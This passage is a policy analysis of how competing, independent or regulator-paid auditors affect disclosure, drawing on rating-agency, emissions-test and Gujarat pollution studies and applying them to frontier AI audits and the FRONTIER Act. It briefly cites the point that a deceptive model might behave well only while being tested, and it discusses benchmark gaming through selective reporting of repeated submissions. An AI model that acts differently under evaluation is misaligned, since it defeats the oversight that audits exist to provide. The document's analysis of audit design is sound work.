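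Receivers may also respond to evidence more gradually than the theory assumes. Wu and Ye cite an experiment by Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego in which receivers' choices shifted steadily with the strength of the evidence instead of switching at a threshold. A gradual response would weaken the undercutting in the running example, where an auditor changed the regulator's decision on almost 600 models by lowering the probability that they were dangerous from 50% to 49.7%.

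### Rivals who can hide facts, and rivals who offer opinions

In other experiments, senders already know the facts and can hide them but not falsify them. According to Wu and Ye's review, disclosure has been incomplete in these experiments because receivers are too optimistic about what silent senders are hiding.

Wu and Ye report that in a 2019 experiment by Sheth, competing senders disclosed more and receivers ended up better off, even though receivers interpreted silence much as they did without competition. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's argument that competition can partly make up for a receiver's lack of skepticism.

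The results are less encouraging when senders can only offer opinions. Marco Battaglini and colleagues compared a legislature advised by one committee with a legislature advised by several that wanted different things. Wu and Ye report that the additional committees didn't provide significantly more information. Battaglini and colleagues attributed this to the extra advice confusing the legislature.

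Two other teams tested Battaglini's earlier theory of asking each expert only about the subject on which that expert has no bias. Their experiments strongly supported the theory when those subjects were independent of each other, but participants departed from it in more complicated settings. A regulator that can't see the evidence behind its auditors' conclusions may have similar difficulties.

### Competing for a client

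Senders in the laboratory experiments earned money only from the receiver's decision, whereas commercial auditors are usually paid by the firm they audit, which wants a favorable report. Competing for that firm's business gives two auditors the same interest in being lenient, but the theory applies only when their interests are opposed.

This can corrupt an auditor that would otherwise be honest. Suppose a product should fail its annual audit. If the auditor passes it anyway, it has a 20% chance of being caught and losing its license, along with future work worth 300. The expected penalty for a false pass is therefore 60.

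If there is only one auditor, the client has to return next year whatever the result. A false pass gains the auditor nothing, so it reports honestly. But if a more lenient rival opens, an auditor that fails the product loses next year's contract, worth 100, so it does better to issue a false pass. Competition may also reduce the value of the license by leaving each auditor with less future work. If that work is worth only 150, the expected penalty falls to 30.

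Commercial rivalry can also remove the disagreement that persuasion theory depends on, because a client that chooses its own auditor can hire a lenient one, and a stricter auditor may never write a report.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's expansion

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to default. The borrowers pay for most ratings, while investors and regulators use them for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, but a smaller agency, Fitch, grew rapidly after a merger in 1997. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth that year to about a third by 2007.

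Fitch's market share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in air, water and road transport only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded to Fitch's growth.

As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

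Becker and Milbourn considered whether something other than competition could explain this. Fitch's growth wasn't related to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch had a large share as in other industries, so Fitch hadn't expanded where defaults were hard to foresee. Bonds that Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, so Fitch attracting the safest borrowers can't explain the results either.

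Still, Fitch's growth wasn't random, and an unmeasured difference between industries could have affected both its market share and the other agencies' ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the question because of this problem. The effect may also depend on which agency gains market share. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

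One of Becker and Milbourn's explanations is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Defaults are rare and may come years after a rating, so investors are slow to discover which agencies are accurate. An agency that rates accurately therefore gives up some business now in the hope of earning more later, which is less attractive if it expects to share the later business with Fitch. This corresponds to the fall in the license's value from 300 to 150 in the example above.

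Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did, so investors could compare several ratings of the same bond, but this didn't prevent the decline. In the theory, two auditors who want the same thing may reveal no more than one would. The rating agencies seem to fit that case better than the zero-sum one, because borrowers paid for all the ratings.

### Emissions tests in New York and Chile

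New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by a little less than 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each new rival led a garage to pass roughly one in every hundred cars it would otherwise have failed.

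The effect is small, but the details suggest that garages were trying to keep their customers. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, didn't become more lenient when more garages were nearby. At other garages, competition mainly affected cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate. It had almost no effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

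Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that lost a customer could also lose repair work, which for one popular model was worth more than $2,200 a year. Garages that had recently opened and still needed customers responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

Chile offers a better test of what happens when a monopoly ends. Its government decides how many firms can inspect vehicles in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies areas where about half had only one firm. It uses data on more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare how the same firms treated the same vehicles before and after a competitor arrived.

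A new competitor raised a vehicle's chance of passing its overall inspection at an existing firm by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test rose from 90% to about 95%, so firms rejected about half as many polluting cars. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in areas where a new competitor entered. Barahona and colleagues found no effect on traffic accidents, perhaps because drivers have their own reasons to repair faulty brakes.

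The increase was largest where a monopoly became a duopoly, and further competitors made little difference. This may explain the small effect in New York, where many garages already had rivals. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has several competing firms, they found almost no effect.

Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new competitor opened. Firms knew about its arrival roughly a year in advance, and Barahona and colleagues suggest that the firms were building a reputation for easy passes. The researchers recommend having firms compete for the right to serve an area, with the government licensing only one firm in each.

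The two studies show what can happen when an audited party can switch to another auditor. Neither tests the theory of competition in persuasion, because no garage gained from proving that another garage's customer had a polluting car.

### Changing the auditors' incentives in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. The rules already included several safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

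These safeguards didn't prevent plants from shopping for cheap and lenient audits. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimate that a proper audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, and that the cost was at the upper end for textile plants, which made up most of their sample. Yet plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Many auditors probably hadn't taken all the required measurements. Several reputable auditors told the researchers that they had scaled back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

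The same team ran a two-year randomized trial with the state's pollution regulator. As Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe, it covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half stayed in the old system. The rest entered a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
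- A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Independent technical teams made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also repeated some measurements at plants in the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. They found that 29% of audits there falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%.

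Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings also fell just below the limit. Under the old system, 73% of their readings for airborne particles did, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%, so auditors still reported too many such readings, but far fewer than before.

Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest auditors. In response to the more accurate reports, plants in the new system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

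The Gujarat trial changed auditors' incentives without adding a rival. Each plant still had one auditor, but the auditor could no longer win the plant's business with a favorable report and eventually earned more by being accurate. This moved the auditors closer to the theoretical case in which an auditor cares only about accuracy, although the remaining false reports show that accuracy wasn't their only concern.

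Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also tried doubling government inspections, from about two to four a year. In preliminary results, inspected plants received more citations but didn't significantly reduce their pollution. 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the research, later reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

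### A simulated market for AI evaluation

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how companies, customers and regulators respond to tests of AI models. The simulation has six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models make decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, and in others all the participants follow fixed rules. Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing about a month.

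In the main study, Dave and colleagues vary whether the evaluator publishes its test questions and how it weights them. They compare developers' scores with how well the models serve the customers who need the abilities being tested. Keeping the tests private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three. In the simulation, private tests weight abilities somewhat differently from public ones, and on those three tests the different weights gave more credit for abilities in which developers were already strong.

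A smaller study examines conflicts of interest when the evaluator is a company that charges developers for each submission. Developers can submit up to ten versions of a model in a round and publish only the best score, and those that pay also get early information about how new tests will be scored. This resembles the earlier case of an auditor that secretly runs ten tests and reports the most favorable result. If the ten versions are equally good and their scores differ only by random measurement error, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

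Dave and colleagues cite Meta as a real example of repeated testing. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena.

Over 30 pairs of runs with fixed rules, the market was slightly more concentrated in a few developers' hands when the evaluator had a conflict of interest than when it didn't, but chance could easily explain the difference. In the two pairs with language models, the market was slightly less concentrated when the evaluator had the conflict. Scores also overstated customer satisfaction more in both of those pairs, by an extra 0.01 on average. Dave and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses and say that two pairs can't establish the size of an effect.

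The simulation has only one evaluator, so it can't show whether competing auditors would disclose more. It also leaves out the evaluator's reputation, which mattered in the study of credit ratings. Customer satisfaction depends on formulas that Dave and colleagues chose, and nobody can check them against a real model's true abilities. The study shows one way a paid evaluator could produce misleading scores, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

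### What carries over to frontier AI

The laboratory evidence gives a regulator some reason to seek out auditors who disagree. In Wu and Ye's main results, the second sender helped mostly by supplying information the first had left out. An opposed AI auditor could do the same even if it didn't change the first auditor's behavior. However, the developer would have to give it enough access to run the missing tests and let the regulator see the results.

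The students also learned the true color after every round, so they could see when they had been misled. A regulator that approves a dangerous model may not find out that it is dangerous for years, if ever.

The evidence suggests that competition for clients can do harm even in a market with few auditors. In Chile, most of the damage came from the first competitor, so an AI developer that can choose between even two or three auditors may be able to put considerable pressure on them. There are also few frontier developers, so losing one could cost an auditor much more than losing one driver costs a garage.

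Auditors that take no fees from developers can still lose access, but if they become too lenient, they may also lose funders who support them because they are independent. The studies of garages and rating agencies can't show which pressure is stronger for these auditors.

The Gujarat system would be harder to reproduce. It relied on having many auditors with similar skills, so almost any of them could audit a given plant. There are only a handful of AI auditors, and they specialize in different questions. Random assignment could easily send an expert on a model's internal workings to assess whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

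Checking AI auditors' work would also be difficult. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney a few days later. A second AI team could repeat a hacking test if the developer kept the same version of the model available, though the result might depend on each team's tools and effort. There is no settled method for repeating a measurement of the risk that a model would undermine human control. A regulator therefore couldn't calculate a figure like Gujarat's 29%, or reward auditors for accuracy, as reliably.

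A regulator also can't easily judge AI auditors by what happens later. Becker and Milbourn could measure outcomes using defaults, and Barahona and colleagues could use air pollution, but serious AI incidents may be too rare for this. If 1% of the models a strict auditor approves later cause a serious incident, compared with 2% for a lenient auditor, a standard statistical calculation shows that a regulator would need about 2,300 approvals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Frontier developers release far too few models for that, so competition could double the share of approved models that cause serious incidents without anyone being able to tell from the incident record.

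## How could a regulator obtain fuller disclosure?

A regulator can change which auditors it hears from, what they can examine and what they must report. Two proposals from 2026 address many of these changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a long-term plan for private auditors with deep access to developers' confidential information. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write it, and those organizations would probably do some of the auditing. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the largest developers hire federally licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations.

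The bill isn't law. Six representatives introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. In early September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no action after its referral to two committees. One cosponsor wanted to add language on containing models and hold a committee vote that month, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill. But in mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. The bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before ending on January 3, 2027.

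### Choosing auditors who disagree

The zero-sum result requires at least two auditors who want opposite decisions. If a panel lacks an opposing auditor, following Ravindran and Cui's advice to add the expert who disagrees most with the others would supply one. Choosing auditors at random works less well. If four in five available auditors lean toward deployment, a random panel of five has about a one-in-three chance of including nobody who leans against it.

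The regulator can't observe what an auditor wants, so it would have to judge this from past reports, public positions and funding. The dissenter might be a group that campaigns for stricter rules, or a rival developer. It would need as much skill and access as the other auditors, but a developer has good reason to resist showing its training methods to a declared opponent.

Proposed rules on independence conflict with the use of partisan auditors. The FRONTIER Act would license only auditors that had demonstrated their independence from the AI industry, which would exclude a rival developer but perhaps not a campaign group. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free from commercial or political influence, which would probably exclude both. The case for a partisan auditor, like the case for one that a competitor controls, depends on how well the regulator can see the evidence.

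### Paying for each side of the case

If there are no natural opponents, the regulator could create them by paying one auditor to look for danger and another to look for signs of safety. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made the best-known argument for this in *Advocates* (1999). They considered a decision-maker who keeps the status quo unless the evidence favors moving in one direction, and who can reward investigators only based on its final decision.

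In an audit version, a regulator plans to approve a model with standard safeguards. It would tighten them if it received evidence of extra danger and loosen them if it received evidence of extra safety. If it received both, they would cancel out and it would keep the standard safeguards. Each search costs the auditor $100,000 and independently has a 30% chance of success, and the regulator can't see whether the auditor has searched.

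Suppose the regulator hires one neutral auditor and promises a bonus if the safeguards change in either direction. Searching for evidence on one side gives the auditor a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching on the other side as well raises that only to 42%, because if the auditor finds both kinds of evidence, the safeguards stay the same and it gets no bonus. The bonus must be at least $833,000 to make the second search worthwhile, and the regulator then pays $350,000 on average for $200,000 of work. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing to the auditor's chances of the bonus, so no bonus would be large enough.

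With two advocates, each earns a bonus only if the safeguards change in the direction it argues for. An advocate that searches has a 21% chance of earning the bonus, so a bonus of about $476,000 covers its costs on average. The regulator pays an average of $200,000 for both searches.

The argument for separate auditors depends on limits on how the regulator can pay them. If the regulator could pay directly for each confirmed finding, as software companies do for security flaws, one auditor could search for evidence on both sides.

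Advocates also have an incentive to hide findings that hurt their side. A neutral auditor on the bonus scheme could likewise earn the bonus by suppressing one of two conflicting findings, but advocates would suppress findings more often. In the earlier example where auditors could hide proof, the regulator made as many mistakes with two opposed auditors as with only the one that favored restriction. A regulator should therefore make results hard to hide before it pays auditors to take sides.

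Paying by outcome would also break with current practice. The FRONTIER Act would bar developers from tying an auditor's pay to the results of the annual compliance audit. That rule wouldn't stop a government from paying an advocate, but an agency that paid someone to argue that a company's product was dangerous would struggle to look impartial.

### Reporting in confidence

A confidential channel helps when rival auditors stay silent because outsiders would misuse what they report. In the model of this case, the auditors disclose everything only if c, the weight they put on keeping outsiders uninformed, is at most 4. If outsiders learn the reports only through a leak, which has probability ℓ, the effective weight falls from c to ℓc. Full disclosure then requires a leak probability of at most 25% if c is 16, and at most 4% if c is 100.

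Fuller disclosure is harder to obtain when more people can read the reports. The FRONTIER Act would send each assessment to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and exempt it from freedom-of-information requests, but the Act would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, possibly in full. If 50 offices each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. With c at 16, the auditors would again disclose only partially, and the regulator would get about 100 in 1,000 decisions wrong.

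Even when audit reports are confidential, outsiders learn which models are dangerous if the regulator restricts exactly those models and announces each restriction. Confidentiality therefore works best when the harm would come from revealing details, such as how to get around a safeguard, rather than from revealing that a model is dangerous.

It also doesn't help with doubts about the auditors' own methods. The auditors would want to keep those doubts from the regulator more than from any other reader, because the regulator could stop relying on their work.

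### Making auditors less dependent on the developer

Fear of losing access gives all auditors the same reason to be lenient with a developer. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that even researchers outside any formal audit need accounts, which the company can restrict. A fixed term that the developer can't cut short or renew would remove most of this pressure, but it would also keep a poor auditor in place until the term ended.

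The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million a day for withholding access from their licensed auditor. But its section on these auditors sets no minimum term for their engagement, so unless later regulations added one, a developer could cooperate fully with its auditor and then replace it with a more agreeable auditor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbors for good-faith auditing, provided auditors follow best practice. The bill would instead protect licensed auditors from any lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. This helps an auditor that missed a danger more than one that reported it.

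A further step would be for the regulator to choose and pay the auditors itself, as in the Gujarat trial. The FRONTIER Act leaves the choice to the developer, but it would have the Commerce Department charge large developers a fee to fund a register of their names, and a similar levy could pay for audits. The main danger is that political pressure would replace commercial pressure. A government that had staked its economic policy on AI might appoint auditors as lenient as any a developer would choose, and one hostile to a particular company might appoint harsh ones.

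If developers still choose their auditors, the regulator can make leniency riskier by repeating audits. In the earlier example, a false pass saved a contract worth 100 and carried a 20% chance of losing future work worth 300. Honesty would be more profitable if repeat audits raised that chance above one in three. If competition had cut the value of the future work to 150, the chance would have to exceed two in three. The bill would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", though not every measurement is repeatable yet.

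### Giving auditors the same reach

Opposed auditors disclose everything only if each can reveal what the other leaves out. In the earlier example with separate scopes, the auditor that favored deployment did not disclose a biological danger that only it could test for. Letting both auditors test for both dangers would restore full disclosure, but the regulator might have to pay for every test twice.

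A regulator could spend less by keeping the second auditor in reserve. The first auditor reports, and the second can test anything the first left unclear. If the two auditors want opposite decisions and the regulator can only allow or restrict the model, the first should disclose everything because it expects a challenge, which leaves the second nothing to test. In Wu and Ye's experiment, though, participants in the second auditor's role often missed their best reply, and those in the first auditor's role could be vague without penalty.

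Having auditors report one after another also backfires when they share a reason to stay silent. A regulator that suspects such a reason, as in the example with malicious outsiders, should collect sealed reports from all of them on the same day. It should still let them discuss their plans beforehand, because two auditors who each hold half of a finding may otherwise both stay silent.

Equal scope means little without equal access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

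- **Black-box:** The auditor can put questions to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how the developer built it. This might suit a minor update.
- **Grey-box:** The auditor also sees some of the model's internal workings and gets substantial background information. This might suit a release with significantly greater abilities.
- **White-box:** The auditor can examine all the internals and retrain the model. This might suit a very large jump in abilities, or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the results.

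By that last criterion, auditors whose reports decide whether a model stays on the market should usually have white-box access. Apollo Research (2026), which would benefit from such a rule, gives another reason for it. A deceptive model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave well only during the test.

Deeper access raises the risk of theft and takes up the developer's staff time. Auditors who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, can probably manage these risks. Cryptography may also help. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial of evaluations inside cryptographically secure environments.

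### A register of tests begun

The theory also assumes that the regulator knows which tests each auditor has run. The regulator could learn this from a register if auditors had to file a short plan there before each test and later add the result or explain why there was none.

A regulator needs to know how many tests an auditor ran to judge how much a reported pass should reassure it. Suppose that a dangerous model passes a test 20% of the time and a safe one passes 90% of the time. A single pass lowers the regulator's probability of danger from 30% to about 9%. But if the auditor secretly ran ten versions of the test with independent errors and reported one pass, the probability should fall only to about 28%, because 89% of dangerous models would pass at least one version.

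Filing plans takes little effort, but publishing them could ruin the tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that evaluators need privacy too, for example to keep test questions away from developers. So the register could be open only to the regulator. An auditor could also file a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan, which would not reveal the plan but would later show whether it had been changed.

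Some audit work doesn't divide neatly into separate tests. A researcher might spend a week probing a model by hand, changing approach after every answer. An automatic log of all queries would record this work, but it would usually be stored on the developer's computers, where the developer could read it.

Neither the FRONTIER Act's audit rules nor its licensing provisions mention such a register. Auditors would have to describe their methods and keep supporting materials for five years, but they could meet both duties with records of only the tests they chose to use. Germer (2026) makes a related criticism in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that the bill's oversight would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

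### Requiring disclosure

The most direct measure is to require auditors to report everything. Under the FRONTIER Act, a senior official of the auditing organization would have to certify that each report "does not omit any material information". The report would also have to describe any limits on the auditor's access. It would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

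A rule like this makes a rival auditor unnecessary if the auditor already has conclusive results and would lose more by hiding them than by reporting them. If an omission has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty must be at least ten times what the auditor gains from hiding the result. The civil fines in the bill's auditing section apply to developers, and an auditor that broke the rules would mainly risk its license.

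The bill would also revoke an auditor's license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives auditors a reason to report every weakness they find, and perhaps some that don't matter, but their dependence on the developer for work gives them a reason to report less. One auditor under opposing pressures can't replace two auditors with opposing interests, because it may settle for a report that neither the developer nor the regulator objects to.

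A duty to report covers only the tests an auditor has run, so it wouldn't change what either auditor in the running example does alone. Xu and Suen's argument suggests that the duty could even make matters worse, because an auditor that can't hide bad results may decide not to look for them.

The regulator therefore has to influence which tests auditors run. Under the FRONTIER Act, a license applicant would submit its benchmarks and methods for approval, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments. This would take some of the choice of tests away from the auditor, as the theory implies a regulator should do when auditors' interests are a problem. But officials would have to know enough to spot a weak plan, and a developer that learned the approved tests could train its models to pass them.

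Auditors can also slant a conclusion without leaving anything out. The bill would have them judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest auditors could disagree widely about that from the same evidence. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. A regulator could require auditors to answer both questions for every test, which would make their judgments easier to check.

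### Evidence for the public

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that outsiders' new access to AI companies yields useful results. In the theory's terms, access only widens an auditor's choice of tests. The regulator learns something when the auditor runs a test and reports the result.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, wants auditors to publish as much of their evidence as they can. She argues that developers' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence, as scientists do. She expects publishing it to have three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they can rarely discuss in private for legal and social reasons. Independent scientists, who gain less from rapid progress than company staff do, could help set standards.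 Readers could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

The third benefit, and the one most relevant to disclosure, is that publishing the evidence lets any knowledgeable reader point out what an auditor overlooked or played down. These readers act as unpaid rivals, and some will disagree with the auditor. But they can't run the missing tests, so they are better at exposing weak reasoning than at finding hidden dangers.

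Publishing audits conflicts with keeping them confidential, because it brings back the shared harm that a private channel removes. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time rule out complete openness, and METR's report on the breach didn't include its prompts or code. Both main proposals call for two versions of each audit, a fuller one for officials and a redacted one for everyone else. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public version of an assessment would have to describe and justify each redaction, and the Under Secretary could review any that officials thought too broad. Readers could then interpret redactions more easily than they can now, because they would know that somebody had seen the missing text.

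### How the two proposals compare

| What fuller disclosure needs | Brundage and colleagues | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors with opposed interests | Auditors free from commercial or political influence | Auditors independent of the AI industry |
| Auditors who don't depend on the developer | Standard terms to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, cooling-off periods for staff, and a search for other ways to pay | The developer chooses and hires the auditor |
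| Several auditors on one question | Subcontractors or consortia where one organization lacks expertise | One licensed auditor, with extra assessments if the government orders them |
| Deep access | In proportion to the scope of the audit and the confidence it is meant to give | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions |
| A regulator that sees the evidence | Full reports go to regulators in some cases | Full reports, with supporting material on request |
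| Checks on the auditors | A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation | Licenses that the government can revoke |

Both proposals are meant to remove auditors' bias, not to make biased auditors compete. A consortium might even reduce competition. If specialists who would otherwise publish separately sign a single report, they count as one auditor in the theory, and none of them can reveal what the group leaves out.

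Large developers would have a second auditor under the FRONTIER Act, since they would also need the annual compliance audit. But the compliance auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, while the licensed auditor would judge whether the framework was adequate. Because they would examine different questions, neither could make up for what the other failed to disclose.

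The bill would also override state laws on auditing frontier models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Those laws include an Illinois act that Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits. Without the override, separate state audits might bring in more auditors, although a developer could hire the same one for all of them.

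Congress's own auditors would report each year on barriers to a "competitive and robust" market for licensed auditors. In that market, auditors would compete for developers' business, the kind of competition that made Chile's inspection firms more lenient. The power to order extra assessments is more promising because, as written, it appears to let the Under Secretary direct any licensed auditor to re-examine a model, including an auditor known to disagree with the one the developer chose.
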